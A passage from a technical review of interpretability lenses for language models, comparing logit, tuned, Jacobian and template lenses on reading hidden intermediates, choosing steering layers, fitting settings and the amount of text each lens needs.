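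However, the comparison changes more than one thing at a time. The tuned lens targets the next token at the current position, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later positions. In poetry, the hidden intermediate may be a rhyme word that the model will say several tokens later, so a lens that includes later positions has an advantage whether it uses derivatives or regression. Jacobian lenses restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on these evaluations. Including later positions therefore seems to account for most of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens, but it can't explain why the tuned lens does worse than the logit lens, since neither includes them. One could separate the two factors by fitting a regression to the same later positions as the Jacobian lens, as in the version that Yan and colleagues analyse mathematically.

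### What the tuned lens adds in early layers

The effect of the training objective depends on the layer. In the first third of the model, the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all give different readouts, none of them meaningful. Between layers 62 and 92, the logit lens begins to show useful intermediates and its readouts gradually approach those of the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens's readouts stay far from both. In the last few layers, all three lenses give the model's next-token prediction.

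In that first third, the matrix $A_\ell$ is close to the identity, so the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost only by its constant $b_\ell$. The tuned lens still predicts the model's output better there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to the constant and conclude that the tuned lens is ignoring the input at these depths.

A short calculation shows how a constant can improve predictions without any information about the prompt. Suppose a lens had to give the same distribution $q$ for every activation. If $p$ is the model's prediction on one text and $\bar p$ is the average of its predictions over the whole fitting corpus, the average loss is

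$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = C - \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log q(v),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $q$. The loss is smallest when $q = \bar p$. The best constant readout is therefore the model's average prediction over the fitting corpus, which on English prose means many common words and punctuation marks, and on computer code many brackets and line breaks.

"Ignoring the input" is a little too strong as a description of the whole readout. When $A_\ell$ is the identity, the scores before normalisation are

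$$W_U(h_\ell + b_\ell) = W_U h_\ell + W_U b_\ell.$$

The first term is what the logit lens uses, and it depends on the prompt. The second term adds a bonus to each token's score that is the same for every prompt, so the improvement over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input. Any word that appears in an early tuned lens readout for one prompt but not for others must come from the first term, which the logit lens would have shown without any fitting.

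The matrix could also stay near the identity for more than one reason. A linear map may not help much at these depths, or training may have left the matrix close to where it began, since the standard recipe starts with the identity. Refitting from a different starting point would help to distinguish these explanations, only the first of which is about the model.

The constant can't explain why "red" appears from layer 38 on the Mars prompt. If it raised "red" enough to rank first regardless of the prompt, "red" would also rank first on the protein prompt, where the tuned lens gives a letter. The matrix must therefore be using something in the activation that predicts "red". The constant may contribute to the whitespace that the tuned lens gives on the poetry prompt and on a prompt with a face drawn in text characters, since whitespace is common in almost any text.

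### Why a regression can run ahead of the model

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. A regression predicts the final state that usually follows a given activation. If activations containing "Mars" usually lead to final states containing "red", the regression learns to turn "Mars" into "red", even when the model only does this twenty layers later. The Jacobian lens instead measures what would happen if the model had slightly more of "Mars" on an arbitrary prompt. Nanda argues that this change is too small to trigger the later computation, so the lens mainly shows what the activation already contains.

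Nanda argues from mechanisms rather than from an experiment, but a small example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose an activation contains $x$ units of "Mars", with $x = 1$ in one text out of ten and $x = 0$ in the others. The model carries these units unchanged to the final layer, so the slope for "Mars" is 1 for both methods. A later layer also adds $g(x)$ units of "red". Since $x$ takes only two values, the regression slope for "red" is $g(1) - g(0)$, while the average derivative is $0.1\,g'(1) + 0.9\,g'(0)$. The table compares three possible rules for the later layer, each of which adds 2 units of "red" when $x = 1$ and none when $x = 0$.

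| How the later layer produces "red" | Regression slope | Average derivative | Derivative on a Mars text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: 2 if $x > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold: 4 times the excess of $x$ over 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Proportional: $2x$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The regression ranks "red" above "Mars" in all three cases because it uses only the start and end of the computation. The average derivative ranks "Mars" first for the switch and the threshold, as Nanda predicts. For the threshold, however, this ranking comes from the averaging rather than the small step. On a text about Mars, the threshold unit is already active, and the derivative is 4 for "red" and 1 for "Mars". The average for "red" falls to 0.4 only because it includes nine texts in which the unit is inactive. So averaging over unrelated prompts, which Nanda's "arbitrary prompt" implies, matters as much as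 the size of the step.

The proportional case is an exception, because if later layers turn "Mars" into "red" by a purely linear operation, the derivative captures that operation completely and the Jacobian lens also gives "red" early. Stein's lemma, from the first section, also limits Nanda's argument. If activations were Gaussian, the average derivative and the regression slope would be equal even for a smooth nonlinear function, because many activations would fall near the threshold, where the derivative is large. The argument therefore requires concepts that are absent from most texts and clearly present in a few. That seems reasonable for "Mars" but less so for a property such as sentence length, which varies continuously.

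If the argument is right, "red" should not yet have much effect on the output at the layers where only the tuned lens shows it. Swaps can test this. According to Nanda's review, swapping the intermediate in Claude's middle layers changes the output significantly more than swapping the answer does. This suggests that the model is still using the intermediate in these layers, which supports the Jacobian lens's account of multihop questions.

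The result was different on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a Jacobian lens to it, mostly using 25 texts of 128 tokens from the Pile. On their multihop questions, swapping the answer was always the more effective intervention. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" are linearly related inside the model, so that adding a "capital city" direction to one roughly gives the other. That would be the proportional case in the table, where using a derivative doesn't prevent the problem. The team compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and simple token baselines but did not report results for a tuned lens, so the experiment doesn't test whether the tuned lens also runs ahead on Qwen.

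### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens by correlation, without the tuned lens's training procedure. They wanted to read concepts such as "photosynthesis" that take up several tokens and therefore have no Jacobian lens direction of their own. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. Claude varied the topic and style and never used the word itself. They then ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position. If $\mu_w$ is that average for word $w$, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, the word's direction, or *template*, is

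$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

To read an activation, one projects it onto the templates and ranks the words. The formula for the templates closely resembles the one for the ridge lens. Up to a scale factor, it is a regularised regression that predicts from the activation whether the passage leads up to $w$. A template can therefore pick up anything that tends to come before its word. If some of the passages for "red" ask about the colour of Mars, the template for "red" will include some of the activation pattern for Mars.

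In early layers, the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate and gives the answer, as the tuned lens does. This is evidence for Nanda's argument, because the template lens has no KL loss, gradient descent or learned constant to favour frequent words. Both lenses use statistical regularities to predict what the model will say. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements to the fitting procedure would reduce the problem.

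Yet a lens built from correlations can be good at finding intermediates. On 126 multihop prompts, the template lens found single-token intermediates almost as often as the Jacobian lens, and its swaps worked slightly more often. On a second set with 50 single-token intermediates, the template lens did slightly better on readouts and slightly worse on swaps. It was clearly better with multi-token concepts, because the Jacobian lens can show only fragments of them, such as "phot". For example, swapping the "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" templates changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

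So correlation alone can't explain the tuned lens's low scores. The fitting text may also play a part. The template lens is fitted on passages written for each word on a variety of topics, so a rare word has its own examples and no single topic should dominate them. The tuned lens is fitted on ordinary text, where common words appear far more often and concepts appear in their usual contexts. This comparison can't separate the effects of text and objective, because the two lenses differ in both. Fitting a tuned lens on the template passages would help separate them.

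The template lens is fitted to upcoming words but doesn't predict them reliably. In a set of transcripts where the next word was in the lens's vocabulary, the final-layer readout ranked that word in the top ten only 67% of the time. A small group of words also ranked highly on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out by hand.

### Choosing a layer for steering

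The comparisons so far concern which words a lens shows. A few studies have also tested whether their own conclusions change when they switch lenses. One of these conclusions concerns *steering*, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a particular output. Steering works at some layers and fails at others, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes choosing the layer where the logit lens most often ranks the correct answer first.

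Billa tested this on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers, using five families of prompts such as "2 + 5 =" and "The opposite of hot is". Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with a chosen target answer minus the average on the other prompts. Billa added the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the target rose, to find the best layer for each family. He then repeated the selection with a tuned lens fitted on 100 million tokens of C4. The percentages in the table compare the steering effect at the layer selected with each lens to the effect at the best layer.

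| Prompt family | Prompts with the target answer | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Geography | 56 | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |
| Sequence | 10 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transform | 4 | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Analogy | 3 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |

The logit lens finds the best layer, or one almost as good, in four of the five families, while the tuned lens does so only for geography. However, two of the logit lens's successes rest on three and four target prompts, and by Billa's own guidelines, fewer than ten may not give a clean steering direction. Without those two families, the logit lens succeeds in two of three and the tuned lens in one. Each lens also fails once by choosing layer 25, the model's last, where steering had almost no effect. Excluding the last layer from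 the search would have ruled out both choices, and Billa's data could be used to check which layers came second.

Billa attributes the logit lens's advantage to how the steering vector takes effect. The model's own normalisation and unembedding turn the vector into words, and the logit lens uses these same two operations, whereas the tuned lens's learned map is not part of the model. This explanation is exact only after the last layer, since a vector added at layer 22 still passes through several others. Most of the best layers are close enough to the end for the approximation to be plausible. Geography is the exception, with the earliest best layer, 22, where the tuned lens puts the right answer first on 70% of the geography prompts and the logit lens on 26%.

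The fitting recipe seems to have mattered less than the objective. Billa trained his tuned lenses with Muon, a recent optimiser, and compared his Pythia-2.8B lens with one published by the research group EleutherAI. The two lenses' accuracies varied across layers in nearly the same way, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens made answers appear two to five layers earlier. Billa made the comparison with a published lens only for Pythia, so the layer choices on Gemma could still depend more on the recipe.

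Billa also trained a small neural network to correct the activation before the unembedding, a more flexible correction than an affine map. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it gave the right continuation more than half the time from layer 1 and over 90% from layer 5, while the logit lens recovered nothing before layer 18. Billa takes this to mean that the early layers contain the answer in a nonlinear form. But he trained the network on 80% of the prompts, so the network itself could have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday.

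Another of his results is a reason to be cautious about early readouts. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the target answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layer 0, but steering in the early layers had no effect. The information needed to predict an answer can be present long before it is in a form usable for steering.

### When does a computation begin?

A tuned lens that makes answers appear earlier can also change where a researcher thinks a computation starts. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters whose internal units take values between 0 and 1, a design meant to make them easier to interpret. Oskin gave the model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completes with "worst", and decoded what each layer adds to the residual stream.

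The logit lens shows words related to the completion only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens first shows them six layers earlier, a difference of half the model's depth. "Worst" is among the top five words for a component of layer 3, and at layer 5 one component gives "opposite" while an attention head gives "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". Oskin concludes that the middle layers work out that the sentence needs a superlative and an antonym, and that the last layers choose the word.

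The comparison changes the reading position as well as the lens. Oskin reads the logit lens at the final position, but the tuned lens at whichever position gives the most relevant words for each component. Searching several positions increases the chance of finding something relevant, so some of the six layers may come from the search. The evidence at layer 3 is also weak, since "worst" is fifth in a list that begins with "confusion", "highlight" and "main". It comes from one prompt on one unusual model, trained with a single random seed.

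Nanda's argument gives a further reason to doubt "worst", because that word is the model's output and a tuned lens might supply it early. The argument applies less easily to "opposite", which isn't the output but describes a step that would help the model reach it. If "opposite" reflects the model's computation, the tuned lens can show intermediate steps as well as skip them. A more direct test would be to remove the layer 5 component and check whether the model still outputs "worst".

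Oskin used the same substitution on a larger scale to count the model's feed-forward units whose output people can name. With the logit lens, 38.7% of 18,432 units qualified. When he also counted units that could be named with the tuned lens, the share rose to 65.3%, with sharp increases in some middle layers. Counting a unit if either lens succeeds can only raise the total, so the increase is partly a result of giving each unit two chances. Still, adding the tuned lens changes the conclusion from most units having no nameable output to most units having one.

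### A depth pattern that stayed the same

A different kind of conclusion held up after a change of lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers can explain a closed model's answers by studying an open model instead. Part of the study compares five open Qwen and Llama models layer by layer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. At each layer, the researchers use the logit lens to get the difference between the scores for "yes"-type and "no"-type answers. They then remove one sentence from the prompt and measure how much this difference changes. Two models agree if the same sentences affect the difference in both.

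Across ten pairs of models, agreement, measured as the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the two models' shifts, is close to zero for roughly the first 55% of the layers. It rises sharply between 55% and 70% of the depth and reaches about 0.40 at the end. A poor lens could produce the same pattern by failing in early layers, so Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis with tuned lenses. They fitted these on a separate set of BoolQ training questions and tested both lenses on the same 100 held-out prompts, with 569 removable segments. They saw no sign that the choice of lens significantly affected their results.

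They call the check exploratory because it uses one random seed, only some layers, and a different amount of training for each model. Fitting on BoolQ also makes the test narrower than fitting on general text would, though it gives the tuned lens a good chance of finding early information about these questions. If the late rise were only a failure of the logit lens, a lens trained on the same kind of question should have shown the rise earlier.

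The measure makes the pattern less sensitive to the choice of lens. It compares one lens's readouts with and without a sentence, so the tuned lens's constant cancels except for its effect on normalisation. That constant accounted for all of the tuned lens's advantage in Claude's early layers. Overall rescaling of the scores also doesn't affect correlations, and averaging over ten pairs of models smooths out changes on individual prompts. Two lenses could therefore produce the same curve and still rank different words first on most prompts.

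## Which settings matter when computing a Jacobian lens?

Computing a Jacobian lens involves averaging derivatives, which requires choosing the target layer, the positions to include, and the kind of average. In the appendix of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues computed five versions of the lens for Sonnet 4.5, using both the mean and the median across texts for each. The versions were fairly consistent in pass@k area and ablation effect, with two small exceptions. Taking the mean with the penultimate layer as target recovered slightly more intermediates, and holding attention patterns fixed sometimes increased the ablation effect.

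### Where the derivative ends and what it passes through

If the target is the penultimate layer, the derivative stops one layer early and the readout omits whatever the last layer adds, just as the logit lens omits what all the remaining layers add. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and contains less meaning, which would explain why including it sometimes adds noisy tokens. Among public lenses, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set for 24 training checkpoints of an open model, uses the penultimate layer, while *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* uses the final one.

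The attention setting concerns which effects the derivative includes. At position $t'$, an attention head outputs a weighted sum $o_{t'} = \sum_s \alpha_{t's} V h_s$, where $\alpha_{t's}$ is the attention paid to position $s$ and $V$ is a fixed matrix. Changing the activation at position $t$ affects this output in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial o_{t'}}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_{t't}V + \sum_s V h_s\,\frac{\partial \alpha_{t's}}{\partial h_t}$$

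The first term describes what the existing attention pattern carries from $t$ to $t'$, and the second describes how the pattern shifts. Freezing attention drops the second term. The ablations run on the unmodified model, so the larger effect can't simply come from running the model with frozen attention. Gurnee and colleagues report no matching gain in pass@k.

The *R-lens*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, changes the derivative in other places. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the backward pass treats the scaling factor in each normalisation and the sigmoid factor in the SiLU activation function as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. The forward pass stays the same.

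These rules address the problem described in the first section, that the lens multiplies a derivative for small changes by a whole activation. SiLU turns $x$ into $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1.76. The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.09, which multiplied by the input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. With $\sigma(x)$ held constant, the derivative is 0.88, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct output. The other two rules have the same purpose. The match is exact only for each individual operation, on the text used to compute its derivative, and averaging over texts makes it inexact.

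Blank and colleagues published an R-lens and an ordinary Jacobian lens for each of eight models, both fitted on the same 25 texts. They report that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes the same advantage and plots both lenses for Qwen3.5. But two of the eight models send each token through only some of their units. For these two, Blank and colleagues tried several sets of rules and published the one with the best readouts, so comparisons on them are biased towards the R-lens.

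The derivative can also include the final normalisation. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) does this because its software returns the final vector already normalised. The usual method averages the derivatives first and normalises once, when someone reads an activation. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to monitor AI agents, points out that the two orders aren't equivalent, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the text.

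### Which positions count

The default lens counts an activation's effect on its own position and on all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also tested these two effects separately. The same-position version covers only processing that stays in place, because information in these models never flows back to earlier positions. This version, in which they also cut attention to other positions, most closely resembles the logit lens. The later-positions version isolates what an activation makes available to the rest of the text.

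The claim of robustness is weakest for the choice to include later positions. Gurnee and colleagues write that their "qualitative results are robust to these choices", while Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reads the same appendix as showing that same-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens. The default lens beats the logit lens substantially on four of the six prompt sets. If the same-position version barely beats the logit lens on those four, it must fall well short of the default. The pass@k results therefore can't be robust to dropping later positions, though they may be robust to the other settings.

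The conflict is smaller for the words the lens shows at a particular layer. Nanda says that, according to the authors, even the same-position version reads better than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as the late-middle ones. Pass@k doesn't capture this advantage because it uses an intermediate's best rank across all layers. If "Mars" is still present near the final layer, where the logit lens works, both lenses get credit for it. Someone who wants to know the layer where "Mars" first appears would still prefer the same-position Jacobian lens to the logit lens.

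*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* counts only the same position in its main experiments and adds the next position as a check. Its results may not carry over to the default Jacobian lens, which also includes later positions.

Researchers also have to choose how to weight the positions. The reference code, *jacobian-lens*, sums over target positions and then averages over source positions. The sum needs no extra computation because, as *Anthropic's J-Lens* explains, each backward pass starts at every valid target position at once. The sum gives equal weight to every pair of a source position and a target position at or after it. A 128-token text has 8,256 such pairs, and in 1.6% of them the source and target are the same position.

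If the researcher instead averages over each source's own targets first, each pair counts more for sources near the end, because they have fewer targets. The same-position share of the weight rises to 4.2%, which moves the lens towards the same-position version. *REVEAL* also warns against replacing the sum with a uniform mean over all pairs, because this can reweight the sources. For the reason given in the first section, this matters only when texts differ in length.

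The right weighting can also depend on the kind of input. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fits Jacobian lenses to models that take images as well as text. It gives image, text and formatting tokens equal weight as groups of sources, so that an image with hundreds of tokens doesn't dominate the average. It counts effects only on text positions.

### What kind of average

Because some texts produce Jacobians far larger than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues also tried taking the median of each matrix entry across texts. If an entry is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.2 in five texts, its mean is 2 and its median is 0.2. But the median can remove rare but real effects. In the threshold example from the previous section, the derivative for "red" is 4 in one text out of ten and 0 in the others, so the mean is 0.4 and the median is 0. This may help explain why the mean did slightly better at finding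 intermediates.

The mean is also easier to compute in parts. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* combines two lenses, each fitted on 125 texts, by averaging their matrices. This wouldn't work with medians, because the medians of two halves don't determine the median of the whole.

A less drastic option is to keep the mean and exclude outliers. Gurnee and colleagues considered dropping positions where the residual stream had an unusually large norm, and whole texts whose Jacobian was unusually large. They also tried leaving out the first several tokens, which have little context, and positions where the next token isn't a letter or number. Neither of the last two exclusions meaningfully improved the lens on Sonnet 4.5.

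Skipping the first tokens of a text removes a disproportionate share of the pairs being averaged, because early positions have the most later positions to affect. In a 128-token text, the first 16 positions are 12.5% of the sources but account for 23% of the pairs. The Qwen3-8B lens skips the first 16 tokens, while the Olmo lenses and Blank and colleagues' lenses skip the first four.

The author of the Olmo lenses lists other conventions that cost four failed attempts at reproducing a published lens, because every wrong version gave plausible numbers:

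- The activation at layer $\ell$ is the vector leaving that layer. Using the vector that enters it gives the neighbouring layer's matrix, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the right one and is easy to mistake for a noisy copy.
- The last position isn't used as a source. It can affect only itself, so its derivative is close to the identity matrix.
- The code averages within each text and then across texts. A pooled mean over all positions would give a 128-token text four times the weight of a 32-token one.

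The last position's importance depends on the weighting. With a sum over targets, it supplies one of 128 same-position terms, or less than 1% of the same-position weight. If the researcher averages over each source's targets first, its share rises to 18%, because it has only one target and averaging doesn't reduce that term's weight.

Some implementations also estimate the matrix instead of computing it row by row. If $c$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one backward pass gives $J^\top c$, and

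$$\mathbb{E}\,[(J^\top c)\,c^\top] = J^\top\,\mathbb{E}[cc^\top] = J^\top.$$

The average over many random vectors approaches the exact matrix. *jspace-lenses* uses 32 random vectors per text for a version of Llama 3.1 with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so each text needs 32 backward passes instead of the exact method's 4,096. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* uses eight. The estimate is right on average, but the random vectors add noise, so two fits on identical text can differ.

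### A few strong position pairs

In their mathematical analysis of the Jacobian lens, Yan and colleagues examine the individual matrices before they are averaged. They define the *energy* of a pair of positions as the squared size of the Jacobian that connects them. A pair has high energy if a small change to the activation at the first position can have a large effect on the final vector at the second.

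Total energy falls towards the later layers, and a small share of the position pairs holds most of it. The strongest pairs form two patterns. In the first, a position is paired with itself or a close neighbour, which Yan and colleagues link to predicting the next token. In the second, many pairs share one position, which affects many later positions or is affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues link this second pattern to a few important concepts and regard the remaining pairs mostly as noise.

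To test this, they built lenses for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs, using the same 200 Wikitext examples each time, and evaluated them on the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues use. One score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, that rank the true next token first. The other is the number of layer-position combinations at which the hidden intermediate appears in the top ten.

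| Pairs in the average | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 50% | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raises the second score by 18%. The gain varies a lot between tasks. It is about 35% on association and order of operations, but on multihop questions the score falls slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. Unlike pass@k, the second score also goes up when a word the lens already finds appears in more layers. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished and report no ablations. They also compared several thresholds on the same prompts they used for the final scores, so 20% may not be the best choice elsewhere.

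Yan and colleagues' filter keeps the largest Jacobians, which is roughly the opposite of excluding outliers. The two approaches don't directly contradict each other, because Gurnee and colleagues considered removing whole positions and texts, while Yan and colleagues select pairs of positions. But large derivatives shouldn't be treated as errors by default. Keeping very few pairs doesn't work either. In a 128-token text, the strongest 1% is 82 pairs, fewer than the number of positions.

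The last two rows are relevant to Nanda's interpretation. The same-position lens keeps 91% of the default lens's score for intermediates. Its score is 20% lower than the default's on multihop questions, where the lens built only from later positions scores highest. On poetry it is only 4% lower, even though later positions should help find a coming rhyme. So on this model, later positions clearly matter for some tasks but matter little for others. The experiment didn't include a logit lens, so it can't show whether the same-position lens does better than one.

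Energy is also an imperfect guide to what ends up in the lens, because it squares each effect while the lens adds effects up. Weak effects can therefore matter more to the lens than their energy suggests, if there are enough of them and they point the same way. Suppose each of the 128 same-position pairs in a text has an effect of 1 on some word's score, and each of the 8,128 other pairs has an effect of 0.02 in the same direction. The same-position pairs then account for 97.5% of the energy but only 44% of the sum.

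### Why averaging favours consistent effects

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) address that second condition in the other mathematical account, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They object that Yan and colleagues use a result for Gaussian activations, while real activations have extreme outliers. They also stress that an average matrix need not resemble any of the matrices being averaged. For each of four open models, they computed 768 Jacobians on texts that included six languages, computer code, news and recipes. The mean Jacobian stretches its inputs in a visibly different pattern from the individual Jacobians.

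Their explanation rests on cancellation. Take a small change to the activation along a direction $v$, and let $r_c$ be the resulting change in the final vector in context $c$. One can split it into a part $m$ that is the same in every context and a part $e_c$ that varies around zero:

$$r_c = m + e_c, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_c] = 0$$

If the contexts are independent, the products of different $e_c$ also average to zero, so for $N$ contexts

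$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_c r_c\Big\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\|e_c\|^2.$$

Averaging over $N$ independent contexts leaves the shared part at full length and shrinks the typical length of the varying part by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. If the shared effect has length 1 and the varying effect has length 10, the varying effect dominates in any single text, but averaging over 1,000 contexts reduces its typical length to about 0.3. This makes precise Gurnee and colleagues' claim that averaging isolates a general disposition to voice a concept.

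Ostrow and colleagues allow the varying parts to be somewhat related across contexts. If their average overlap between contexts is at most a fraction $\eta$ of their average squared strength, and that average squared strength is no greater than the squared strength of the shared response, then what remains of them after averaging is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times as strong as the shared response. For example, an overlap of 1% leaves at most 10% of the shared response's strength.

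The same cancellation happens across later positions. Ostrow and colleagues write the strength with which the averaged matrix $J$ responds to a direction $v$ of length 1 as a product of three factors:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect before any cancellation, $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction left after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. An effect that reverses sign with every token has a $\rho_\tau$ near zero, however large it is. The lens should therefore show properties that persist for a while, such as a document's topic, more strongly than properties that change from word to word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose recovering the fast-changing properties by giving the later positions weights that oscillate at a chosen frequency.

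None of the three factors measures how much activations vary along $v$. In a two-dimensional example based on the proof, one direction has the same effect everywhere, while the effect of the other changes sign between contexts and between positions. The averaged matrix keeps only the first direction. If the activation variance is a hundred times larger along the second direction, the lens selects a direction that explains about 1% of the variance. If the two variances are swapped, the lens selects the same direction, which now explains about 99%. The theory is therefore compatible with the finding that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of activation variance, but doesn't predict it. A ridge lens does depend on activation variance, because its penalty weakens directions along which activations vary little.

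Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables. They could set each variable's persistence, rate of change and dependence on context separately. When they changed the persistence or the rate, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. The results for context were noisier, and a variable whose effect should have cancelled completely kept a much higher $\rho_c$ than predicted. The researchers haven't tested the theory on a large language model.

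Their sums also start at the next position, so strictly they describe the later-positions version of the lens. The default lens also includes the same position, where every layer passes its input along and adds to it. This contributes an identity matrix in every text, which averaging can't reduce. The Olmo lenses show how large that contribution is. Their author multiplied the same 32 random directions by each model's transposed lens matrix. The results for the trained and untrained models had a cosine similarity of 0.51, which fell to 0.008 after the identity's contribution (the original directions) was subtracted. Two Jacobian lenses can therefore look similar partly because both models have residual streams.

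Cancellation may also explain the result for frozen attention. The shift in attention depends on what all the other positions contain, so it should vary more between texts than the information carried by a fixed attention pattern. A finite average would then keep some of this variation as noise, which freezing removes. Nobody has tested this explanation, but comparing $\rho_c$ for the two terms in the attention formula above could test it.

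### What this predicts about a different corpus

Cancellation removes differences between contexts within the fitting corpus. It doesn't remove what those contexts have in common, even if other kinds of text don't share it. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average responses to the same direction in two corpora, a lens fitted on a mixture with a share $p$ of corpus A converges to

$$m_{\text{mix}} = p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_B.$$

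Replacing one fitting corpus with another should barely change the lens's output for directions that have the same effect in both. But a direction for the British capital might raise "London" by 1 in English text and "伦敦" by 1 in Chinese text. A lens fitted on English would then give "London", one fitted on Chinese would give "伦敦", and one fitted on an even mixture would raise both by 0.5. Effects with opposite signs in the two corpora would cancel in the mixture, even though each is consistent within its own corpus.

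Adding more text from the same corpus reduces the noise around $m_A$ or $m_B$ but doesn't bring the two closer together. This is consistent with He and colleagues' results on Qwen3.5-9B, where using more texts per lens barely changed how often the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token (51–80% with 100 texts, 54–79% with 300). A direct test would measure the responses $m_A$ and $m_B$ for each token's direction and check whether the tokens with the largest differences are the ones whose ranks change.

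## How much text does a stable lens need?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses to Sonnet 4.5 using between 1 and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They scored each lens by pass@k area and ablation effect. With as few as 10 prompts (1,280 tokens, or about two pages of English), the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens. More prompts brought only modest improvements.

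Using fewer prompts matters because the compute needed to fit the lens grows in proportion to their number. For a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the exact method needs about 41,000 backward passes for 10 prompts and 4.1 million for 1,000. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers a 10-prompt lens feasible even for frontier models. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses. A lens fitted on few prompts suits that purpose, because later experiments can rule out the wrong words.

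Beating both baselines is a weak test on multihop and association prompts, where even the 1,000-prompt lens does only modestly better than the logit lens. The sweep also covers only the Jacobian lens, so it doesn't show how a tuned lens would do with 1,280 tokens, though it would probably do badly.

### What each text contributes

At a width of 4,096, a lens has a matrix of about 16.8 million numbers for each layer, and a tuned lens also adds a constant vector of 4,096 numbers. The table compares this size with the amounts of text researchers have used to fit lenses. Billa's tuned lens was for a smaller model, so the last column of its row shows how the same amount of text would compare at a width of 4,096.

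| Lens | Fitting tokens | Tokens per number in a 4,096-wide map |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, 10 prompts | 1,280 | 0.00008 |
| Jacobian, 1,000 prompts | 128,000 | 0.008 |
| Tuned, Belrose and colleagues (2023) | 65.5 million | 3.9 |
| Tuned, Billa (2026) | 100 million | 6.0 |

The Jacobian lens works with so few tokens because the backward passes compute all 16.8 million matrix entries for each text. Ten texts give ten measurements of every entry, and each measurement is already an average over thousands of position pairs. The part of the matrix that comes from the residual stream carrying its contents forward is the same in every text, so it needs no averaging.

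A trained map learns only from the activations that occur in its fitting text. If training starts from the identity and uses gradient descent, the matrix after training has the form

$$A = I - \sum_i g_i h_i^\top,$$

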